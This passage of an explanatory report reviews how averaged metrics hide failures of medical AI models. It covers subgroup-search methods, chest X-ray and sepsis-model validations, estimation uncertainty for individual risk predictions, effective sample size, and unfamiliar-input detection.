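*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers train image networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the picture, so a group that differs only in this way may leave little trace in the network's representation. It adds that sorting patients by recorded attributes cannot reveal a group whose common feature is missing from the records. Unknown groups are also a problem for retraining, because methods for improving a model's performance in its worst group usually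 assume that developers already know, or can approximate, the groups, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out.

### Searching for groups in hospital records

Hospital records list diagnoses, so software can search through combinations of them. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe a method called AFISP. The user supplies a finished model, a set of patients with known outcomes and a list of patient features, but no groups. The search then goes as follows:

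1. Choose a fraction of the patients, α, and find the subset of that size with the worst expected performance. If *W* stands for a patient's features and ℓ for the model's error, AFISP looks for the set *S* of feature values that makes the average of ℓ among patients with *W* in *S* as large as possible.
2. Repeat this for smaller and smaller fractions, and pick the largest subset in which performance falls below an acceptable level.
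3. Fit simple rules, with up to three features each, that distinguish patients in this subset from everyone else. An example is "anaemia and nonspecific lung disease".
4. Test the model on all patients who fit each rule, and keep the rules for which performance is significantly and substantially worse.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built the model themselves, imitating one that 19 hospitals had used, so their results do not apply to the original. The test data were 60,998 hospital stays, and the 91 features included more than 80 comorbidities. The acceptable level was an AUROC of 0.944, which a simpler model had achieved. AFISP found 13 groups below it, including these:

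| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60,998 | 0.986 (0.985–0.987) |
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease without infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |

Nine of the 13 groups involve a combination of features, so an auditor who checked one feature at a time would have missed them. The evidence is strong for the worst groups, whose intervals lie far below 0.944. It is weaker for the last group in the table, whose interval includes 0.944 even though the reported p-value is below 0.0001. Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the groups and tested them on the same patients, which tends to make the worst groups look worse than they would in new data. Eight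 of the 13 groups involve lung disease or respiratory failure, so the list contains fewer than 13 separate problems.

An older program, Slice Finder, checks every combination of up to two features. It examined 34,716 combinations and flagged 748, including all 13 of AFISP's groups. In a simulation with one planted group in which the model performed poorly, Slice Finder found the group in about 95% of runs and AFISP in 83%, but AFISP is much faster when there are thousands of features. Neither program can find a group that is missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that works badly for patients with HIV. AFISP could not discover this problem if the test data contained few or no such patients. The smallest group AFISP reported had 306 patients, about 15 times the 20 transplant recipients in the invented study of 10,000.

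### When better models do worse at a second hospital

When researchers compare many models, those that are more accurate in one setting are usually more accurate in a new one too, so a hospital might reasonably pick the model with the best average results elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this pattern holds in all parts of the new data.

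They trained 1,800 models to tell abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones, using four collections of images, and ran the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched the fifth collection for a set of X-rays on which this correlation was as low as possible. It gives each X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation, while keeping their sum close to a chosen number of X-rays. With that number set at 55,000, about three-quarters of the collection, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the first four collections tended to be less accurate on the selected X-rays.

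In MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range comes from the largest subsets OODSelect found with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The 75% is for chest X-rays and the 6% is for recognizing objects in sketches, while two tests on tissue slides gave 25% and 40%. A correlation of −0.3 is only a weak tendency for models that are better on average to do worse on the subset, so the best model need not come last.

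Selecting patients by model error can be almost enough by itself to produce a large group in which the better model does worse. Suppose model A is correct for 850 of 1,000 patients at a second hospital and model B for 750. Both are correct for 700 patients, only A for 150, only B for 50, and neither for the other 100. If we exclude the 150 patients for whom only A was correct, B is correct for 750 of the remaining 850 and A for 700. Solely because of that exclusion, A is less accurate than B across a group containing 85% of the patients.

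So the 75% does not estimate how many patients a hospital's best model would fail. But selection alone does not explain the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the X-rays using some of their models and measured the correlation on others. It was still negative, though weaker, when the two sets of models had different kinds of architecture, so the algorithm had not merely exploited chance errors by particular models. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen X-rays and was near zero on those that models most often got wrong, so the selected images were not just the hardest ones.

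But the new models were tested on the same X-rays, so this check does not show that the pattern would recur in new patients. It also does not tell a doctor which patients are affected. The selected X-rays differed from the full collection in sex, race and some clinical findings, but not by enough to identify individuals. For example, one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them. The preprint by Salaudeen and colleagues says the usual positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different cases, but the published abstract says more cautiously that it "can be".

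### A missed diagnosis behind an average score

Some models fail on an entire diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, audited five models that take an image and a question and reply in words. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14. For each of seven findings, 432 X-rays showed it and 432 did not, with equal numbers from each sex and age band. One model answered "no" to almost everything, so they left it out of the comparison by finding. The other four gave these results:

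| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Share of atelectasis found | Share of pneumothorax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 95% | 38% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 63% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 2% | 0% |

MedGemma, the most accurate model overall, found far fewer collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) than Lingshu. It found nearly all cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, and were right half the time only because half the X-rays showed none. If 5% of patients had had a pneumothorax, answering "no" every time would have been 95% accurate.

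On the pneumothorax questions, Qwen2.5-VL's confidence averaged 97.6% while its accuracy was 50%, so its confidence was no help in spotting its errors. Kale and Bajwa measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. The written explanations did not help either, because they correctly described the signs of a collapsed lung but then stated that these signs were absent.

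Neither rewording the question nor using sharper images helped Qwen2.5-VL. Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Both models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest. Yet a simple classifier trained on Qwen2.5-VL's internal state detected pneumothorax in that collection with an AUROC of 0.72, so the model contained some relevant information that its answers did not reflect.

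These models are small and openly available, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Kale and Bajwa also tested two larger ones. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL found 19 of the 432 collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), while a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma found 57%, compared with 38% for the smaller version. They did not test the leading commercial models, which may or may not fail in the same way. The results show that related models need separate tests, since Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical adaptations of Qwen2.5-VL but only Lingshu could find pneumothorax.

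### The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (University of Michigan, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

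Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*

According to Singh, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's definition is less useful to hospitals and patients, though its analysis was not wrong.

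Epic replied, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could not have improved the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. They make up about 7% of the roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis. Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. That result and the low AUROC could both be correct, since an alert can prompt useful care even if the model ranks patients poorly.

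Later work found a problem similar to the one with chest drains. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the Epic sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. The model had apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse results at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. This suggests that the model performs worse on complicated patients, but doesn't prove it, because the hospitals may differ in other ways.

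In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals adapt using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four American health systems and compared it with the first version on the same patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

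| Evaluation | Version | Hospital stays or visits | AUROC | Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |

The figures in the last column are not fully comparable, because the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the Michigan threshold and 60% at the others. But within Wong and colleagues' study, the second version was better than the first at every site. It was also fairly accurate when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

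The new averages still mask large differences. Dutta and colleagues' overall AUROC of 0.89 includes 135,163 visits by people who went home from the emergency department. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, who had about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall figure is higher because many of its comparisons are easy ones between a very sick patient and someone well enough to go home. The 0.75 is more relevant to a doctor treating an admitted patient.

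Dutta and colleagues point out that ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are seriously ill, because their risks are more alike. This probably explains some of AFISP's results too, since many of its groups consist of very sick people. A low AUROC in such a group shows that the model ranks its members poorly. An auditor would have to check calibration within the group to find out whether the model underestimates their risk.

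### Which groups researchers choose to check

Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Dutta and colleagues also compared patients by urgency, route of admission and type of hospital. Neither team reported results for patients with particular comorbidities.

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 66 (90%) defined groups by demographic variables, most often sex or race, and 10 (14%) used clinical variables. Only one study used comorbidities, and those were cardiovascular disease and diabetes, both common conditions. The review covers a single database and only papers containing the phrase "bias mitigation", so it probably missed audits from other lines of research, such as work on hidden stratification.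 It is good evidence about what fairness researchers check, but weaker evidence about medical AI in general.

There are good reasons to check a model's performance by demographic group, and these groups are usually large enough to give clear results. But a model can perform equally well for men and women, and for every ethnic group, and still perform poorly for the transplant recipients in each group.

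One way to find overlooked groups is to ask people who know the patients. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford, and asked whether some patients were more likely than others to be harmed. The answers yielded 11 groups, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. If asked the same question about a heart-attack model, a transplant cardiologist would probably mention patients who cannot feel chest pain.

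### Multiple tests and small groups

Naming a group in advance also has a statistical advantage. An auditor who tests 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms even if the model works equally well in all of them. Testing Slice Finder's 34,716 combinations would produce about 1,700. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues used a refined version of it. But a stricter threshold makes it harder to detect a real problem in a small group.

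Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients overall, and an auditor has 20 transplant recipients to test it on. If the auditor plans a single test of recipients in advance, four errors are enough to flag a problem, because four or more would occur only 1.6% of the time if the error rate among recipients were also 5%. If the auditor instead searches 34,716 combinations of patient characteristics, and recipients are one of them, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to nine errors. If the true error rate among recipients is 25%, the planned test will detect the problem 77% of the time and the search will detect it 4% of the time.

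The correction is stricter than necessary when many groups overlap, as they do here, but the difference is still large. A broad search is more useful for suggesting groups that auditors can then test on new patients. Finding no failure in a group of only 20 patients is also weak evidence that the model works for that group.

### The case for recurring local validation

Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, and their results show why this is risky. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold. The second version also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition during that time, so the model had no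 usable score for them. A hospital can learn which threshold it needs, and how many of its patients would lack a usable score, only from its own records.

One test is not enough, because patients, equipment and treatments change, and developers update their models. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest rerunning AFISP as new data arrive, partly to find groups that were previously too small to detect. It is less clear how often to repeat the test. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in the sepsis model's performance over almost six months, so testing a stable model very frequently may add little.

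Testing a model becomes harder once doctors can see its output. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures. Because these orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by storing the model's scores without showing them to clinicians. Hospitals can do the same before they start using a model's alerts, but not once they depend on them.

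Local validation also has to report results separately for the groups that matter, not just as an average. A hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year will see about 100 transplant recipients if they make up 0.2% of its patients. Only about 10 of them would be having heart attacks, so it would take 30 years to collect the 300 cases needed to confirm a miss rate below 1%. Thirty such hospitals could do it in a year if they all recorded transplants and pooled their results.

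## Retraining experiments on how far one patient's risk estimate moves

Pooled hospital records could show how often a model misses heart attacks in transplant recipients as a group, but not how much one recipient's 2% risk estimate depends on the patients and methods used to build the model. To measure that, researchers rebuild the model many times, changing the sample or the method each time, and compare the estimates that the different versions give for the same person. It matters little which version the hospital bought if her estimates all fall between 1% and 3%, but if they range from 1% to 40%, the 2% is partly due to which patients and methods the developers happened to use.

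### Rebuilding a model from other samples

The simplest experiment uses bootstrapping, the resampling method from internal validation. Researchers repeat every model-building step on each resample and record the patient's predicted risk. Ensor does this in *Harnessing uncertainty in clinical prediction models using Stata* for a model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care. One patient had a predicted risk of 25%, but the rebuilt models gave estimates from 0% to 82.5%.

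Small samples make this much worse. Ensor shows ten models built the same way from different samples of 100 patients. Only four used creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, although a model built from a large sample did use it. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 500 heart-attack patients, in which one person's estimated 30-day risk of death was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A review that Ensor cites found that 73% of published models had too few patients.

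Barreñada and colleagues call this variation estimation uncertainty, and point out that it is only one reason a patient's estimate could have been different. Model uncertainty arises because developers also choose a type of model and decide how to handle each input, and other defensible choices would have given other estimates. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in how hospitals measure things and in which patients they treat. Developers normally publish a single model, so a doctor who uses it sees none of this variation.

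### 59,400 models and the same 100 women

Barreñada and colleagues measured all three kinds of uncertainty in models that estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The models use six facts: the woman's age, the size of the tumour, how much of it is solid, the level of a blood marker called CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether ultrasound shows blood flow in small growths inside the tumour. The researchers set aside 100 real patients from Leuven in Belgium, 49 of whom had cancer, and varied how they built the models for them:

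- 33 methods, of which 27 were forms of logistic regression (an equation that adds up weighted inputs) and 6 used decision trees
- 6 ways of preparing the data, combining two definitions of tumour size with three ways of dealing with missing CA125 results
- 3 hospitals as the source of the development data, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö

Multiplying these gives 594 ways to build a model. Barreñada and colleagues applied each to 100 random samples, which produced 59,400 models and therefore 59,400 risk estimates for every woman. They ran the whole experiment with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. None of the hospitals had 10,000 patients, so the researchers used software to generate artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones.

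The 95% range reported for each woman is the distance between her lowest and highest risk estimates after the bottom 2.5% and top 2.5% are removed. A range of 0.39 could mean, for example, that her estimated risk was 10% with some models and 49% with others.

| Patients in each sample | Mean 95% range when only the sample changes | Mean 95% range when everything changes | Decision uncertainty when only the sample changes | Decision uncertainty when everything changes |
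|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 patients, an interval that allowed only for sampling would have made these estimates look about ten times more certain than they were. The mean AUROC, the usual measure of performance, was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so it did not show the difference. The 95% range also varied between women, from 0.06 to 0.98 in the largest samples.

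Decision uncertainty is the share of models that disagree with the majority about what to do. Barreñada and colleagues used a common threshold for recommending specialist surgery, a 10% risk of cancer. If 70 of 100 models put a woman above 10% and 30 put her below it, her decision uncertainty is 30%. The highest possible value is 50%, when the models split evenly. The average of 11% combines women on whom every model agreed with women on whom the models split almost evenly.

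Some of this spread comes from models that a careful developer would not have built. With 10,000 patients, the models varied in quality, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.98. Some methods reduced age and other measurements to "above or below the median", which Barreñada and colleagues list among the practices that experts discourage. One way of filling in missing CA125 results used the patient's outcome, which a doctor would not yet know. On the other hand, every model used the same six facts, and the estimates would probably have varied more if developers had chosen different ones.

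The figures also don't apply directly to heart attacks in an emergency department. Malignant tumours were common in these data, so one patient's risk estimates could vary widely, whereas estimates of a rare event tend to stay within a few percentage points of each other. Even a small range can matter if the threshold for acting falls inside it.

### Why more data barely reduced the disagreement

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Going from 400 patients to 10,000 multiplies the sample by 25, so it should divide the range by 5, from 0.22 to 0.044. The observed range was 0.04.

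The other differences do not average out in this way. Half of the tumours in the Rome data were malignant, compared with 23% in Malmö. A larger sample from Malmö makes the estimates for Malmö more precise, but it doesn't bring them closer to those from Rome. The way a measurement is defined can have a similar effect. Among the 100 test patients, the median share of solid tissue was about 21% when doctors calculated it from diameters and 1% when they calculated it from volumes.

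Barreñada and colleagues also varied each source of variation separately. Changing only the method gave a mean 95% range of 0.22 with 400 patients and 0.18 with 10,000. For logistic regression, changing only the hospital gave 0.15 with 400 patients and 0.11 with 10,000, and changing only the data preparation gave 0.11 and 0.09. The hospital figure is probably too low for medicine in general, because the study compared only three hospitals, all of which were collecting data on ovarian tumours for research.

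Individual estimates can move this much while the AUROC hardly changes, because rebuilding a model can alter many probabilities without much altering their order. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) built a model of death after a heart attack on 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717 others. The AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.83. When they also allowed for the different models that other development samples could have produced, the interval widened only slightly, to 0.72 to 0.84. Calibration was much less stable. There were 24% fewer deaths than the model predicted, with an interval of 8% to 37% fewer. Allowing for other development samples widened this interval to between 44% fewer and 2% more, so a rebuilt model might have been well calibrated on average.

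Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that alternative models nobody built still matter to a hospital that uses only one, because they show how strong the evidence behind that model is and because developers often revise models that doctors use. They accept that researchers have to test the actual product. The alternatives also matter for a single patient, because if several equally good models would give her very different risks, the hospital has no particular reason to trust its own model's estimate over the others.

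However, agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. If a team built 594 heart-attack models without a field for a transplant, they might all give the invented patient a risk close to 2%, and they would all be wrong because the transplant was missing from their inputs.

### How many similar patients an estimate rests on

A range or standard error is hard to interpret without statistical training. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed turning it into a number of patients. Imagine that, instead of using a model, a hospital had followed *n* people exactly like this patient and counted how many had the outcome. Each person's outcome is 1 or 0, and if the risk is *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent outcomes has a variance *n* times smaller. The effective sample size is the value of *n* that would make the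 simple count exactly as uncertain as the model's prediction:

*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* = variance of the prediction

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the prediction

For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. The variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, which divided by 0.0025 gives 36. Her estimate is therefore about as reliable as a rate observed in 36 similar patients, even if the developers had records from many thousands. With half the standard error, the number would be 144.

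Thomassen and colleagues tried this on 1,214 people who had had a heart attack, 28 of whom arrived at hospital in shock, meaning their circulation was failing. In a model that used age and shock to predict death within 30 days, the effective sample sizes for those 28 patients ranged from 22 to 56, so it would be misleading to tell one of them that the prediction came from a study of 1,214 people.

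"Similar" here means similar in the inputs the model uses. Thomassen and colleagues compared this model with one that used age alone. Patients in shock had far larger effective sample sizes in the simpler model, because everyone of their age counted as similar to them. Their estimates looked better supported but left out shock, one of the strongest predictors of death. The same would happen to the transplant recipient if the model had no transplant field. Women with their own hearts would count as similar to her, and her effective sample size might well be in the hundreds. With a transplant field and 20 recipients in the development data, it would probably fall to about 20.

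### Five heart-attack models with nearly the same AUROC

The original formula applied only to regression models. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to machine learning. They build a model, use it to simulate new outcomes for the development patients, rebuild the model on the simulated data, and repeat this 200 times. They then put the variance of a patient's 200 predictions into the formula.

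They applied it to five types of model that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. All five used the same candidate inputs and data from the same 23,034 American patients. The researchers measured the models' AUROC on 17,796 patients from other countries.

| Model | AUROC | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
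| Elastic net (regression with weights held closer to zero) | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.82 | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many separate trees) | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, the average death rate in these data, the standard error is half a percentage point with an effective sample size of 2,532 and 13 points with an effective sample size of 4. A hospital that compared the models by AUROC would have seen almost no difference. Even logistic regression, which had the highest median effective sample size, gave at least one patient an estimate based on the equivalent of 12 people out of 23,034.

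The random forest's median effective sample size of 4 may be too low. Thomassen and colleagues calculated effective sample sizes for the same patients they had used to build the models. A random forest can fit those patients so closely that each patient's estimate swings with their own simulated outcome, which would not happen with a new patient. The researchers also left the forest at its default settings to save computing time. But when Barreñada and colleagues tuned their random forests and tested them on new patients, the estimates still varied more than those from logistic regression. With 10,000 development patients and only the sample changing, the mean 95% range was 0.17 for random forests and 0.04 for logistic regression.

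A more basic limitation is that effective sample size assumes the model is correct. It covers estimation uncertainty but leaves out nearly all of the model and applicability uncertainty that dominated the ovarian-tumour experiment. A large value means the estimate would stay much the same if the developers repeated their work on another sample, but the estimate could still be consistently wrong.

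The measure can even make an error look like good evidence. In logistic regression, the effective sample size is approximately

*n* = 1 / (variance of the score × *p*(1 − *p*))

where the score is the total on the log-odds scale from which the model calculates the risk. As *p* approaches zero, so does the bottom of the fraction, and *n* becomes very large. This is how some patients with very low predicted risks reached effective sample sizes above 60,000, more than twice the number of people in the data. Suppose the transplant recipient's score has a standard error of 0.5. At a risk of 10%, her effective sample size would be 44. The model wrongly subtracts 1.7 from her score because she has no chest pain, which takes her risk down to 2%. If the standard error stays the same, her effective sample size rises to about 200. The mistake has made her estimate look more than four times better supported.

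So a low effective sample size is a useful warning, but a high one is only weak reassurance. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a possible starting point, that a model should give no prediction if the effective sample size is below 10. *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026) still lists that figure with a question mark. The threshold is lenient because, at a risk of 10%, an effective sample size of 10 means a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. The estimate would pass even though one could hardly tell from the data whether the risk was 1% or 25%.

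### The case for showing uncertainty

Some tools already show an interval around a patient's risk estimate. CRASH, which predicts outcomes after a head injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. IMPACT, a similar tool, shows only a single figure. Riley and colleagues argue that predictions should be reported with their uncertainty, as treatment effects in clinical trials already are.

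Much of the argument concerns regulators and guideline writers, who never meet the patient but need to know if a model is unstable before they recommend it. Uncertainty can also reveal unfairness, because estimates are less certain for people whose combination of characteristics was rare in the development data, which a single risk estimate doesn't show. A doctor could look at how much of a patient's uncertainty falls on each side of the treatment threshold. If 60% is below and 40% above, it may be worth getting more information before deciding.

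Riley and colleagues also asked patient groups, who generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant saying that the patient had a 70% chance of survival, and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want to hear about it. The participants were engaged volunteers, so their views don't show how many patients overall want this information.

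Allowing for uncertainty can change the recommendation. In Riley and colleagues' example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, which favours a biopsy, but averaging over the bootstrapped versions of the model lowers it to 4.7%, below his threshold. However, someone whose risk is that close to his own threshold is nearly indifferent between the two options, so he loses little by choosing the wrong one.

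### The case against

A patient who is told that 30 out of 100 people like her will die within five years already has to accept that nobody knows whether she will be one of the 30. Adding that the 30 might really be 20 or 45 can make the explanation too complicated. Riley and colleagues take this objection seriously, along with concerns that such information may make patients anxious or less trusting, and they do not recommend that doctors show patients this uncertainty in the estimate by default.

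A decision-theory argument, related to the defence of acting on averages, holds that the width of the interval around a risk estimate should make no difference when a doctor has to decide immediately whether to test. Suppose two patients each have an estimated risk of 10%, but one estimate is precise while the other patient's risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. Among 100 patients like either of them, about 10 will have the condition, so the expected benefits and harms of testing are the same for both. Steyerberg treats it as an open question whether uncertainty about the risk itself ever changes the best decision.

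That argument holds only when the doctor cannot learn more. If one question or blood test could separate patients with a 2% risk from those with an 18% risk, as a question about previous operations could for the transplant recipient, the doctor has a reason to ask or test when the estimate is uncertain but not when it is precise.

A more serious problem is that an interval may mislead. Most intervals capture only estimation uncertainty, because developers can calculate it from their own data. In the ovarian-tumour experiment, such an interval would have shown a range of 0.04 when the full range was 0.39. A patient who sees a narrow interval could reasonably conclude that the estimate is reliable, and might have been more cautious with no interval. Steyerberg thinks the uncertainty cannot be fully quantified, because there are too many ways to build a model. Any displayed interval should therefore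 carry a plain warning that it leaves out differences between methods and hospitals.

### What happens when people see the uncertainty

Research on how people react to being told about uncertainty is mixed, and little of it concerns individual risk estimates. Thomassen and colleagues cite studies in which confidence intervals hardly changed how patients perceived their risk but made them more worried. In a vignette study, *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, hearing about unlikely but frightening diagnoses worried some participants and reassured others that the doctor had been thorough.

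*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports parallel randomised trials in which members of the public read about research on wearing glasses to avoid covid-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy to readers in Norway. The effect in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. Lower trust is not necessarily harmful, because people should trust a weak estimate less.

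How a clinician explains the uncertainty may matter more than the number. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial in which one group of surgical patients had a structured conversation about AI information. The conversation acknowledged that this information can be general or uncertain, and explained that clinicians remained responsible for interpreting it. Compared with patients who received general support, these patients felt less uncertain about the AI information and trusted the clinical team more. The trial tested the whole conversation, so it does not show what effect an interval alone would have had.

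Less is known about the effect on clinicians' decisions. A planned randomised study registered at the University of California, San Francisco, with a target of 100 participants, will test whether adding a 95% interval to an AI's probability improves diagnostic accuracy, including when the AI is misleading.

Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a risk estimate is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age, sex and disease stage. They note that a patient who hears only about people of similar age and with similar comorbidities might ask whether any of them were women. For the invented patient, the useful question would be how many of them had a transplanted heart. If the model has no transplant field, she can't learn this from the effective sample size or the interval, and her doctor would have to ask the developers who was in their data.

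## Tools that measure how unfamiliar a patient is

Programs called out-of-distribution detectors can do part of this checking automatically. A detector scores how unfamiliar each patient's data are, and the hospital picks a cut-off above which the doctor gets a warning or the model gives no output. The score doesn't depend on the patient's outcome, so the detector can calculate it while she is still in the emergency department.

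### Why confidence does not measure familiarity

Most models already produce a confidence score, which doesn't measure how unfamiliar a patient is, though it can look as if it does. A model that gives the transplant recipient a 2% risk of a heart attack is in effect 98% confident that she isn't having one. The 98% describes only how far her result is from the opposite answer, and it could be the same whether the developers had data on thousands of patients like her or none.

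A regression model's confidence can rise as a patient becomes less familiar. Suppose a blood test adds 1 to a patient's score and her total is −2.2, a risk of 10%. If someone types the decimal point one place too far to the right, the test adds 10 instead, her total becomes 6.8 and her predicted risk becomes 99.9%, even though nobody in the development data had such a value. A decision tree sends every value beyond its last cut-off down the same branch, so an absurd value produces the same prediction, with the same confidence, as a merely high one. Nothing in the output shows that the value is wrong.

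Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested this on intensive-care records by multiplying one randomly chosen input by up to 10,000 and checking whether models that predict death in hospital became less certain. Most became more certain. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the test with newer methods. They measured performance by AUROC, here the chance that an altered record gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a genuine one. With one neural network's lack of confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.49 for inputs multiplied by 10 and 0.17 for inputs multiplied by 1,000, so the network was usually more confident about the most corrupted records than about real patients. A transformer, a newer type of network, did better, with an AUROC of 0.71 for the larger change.

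### How the main detectors work

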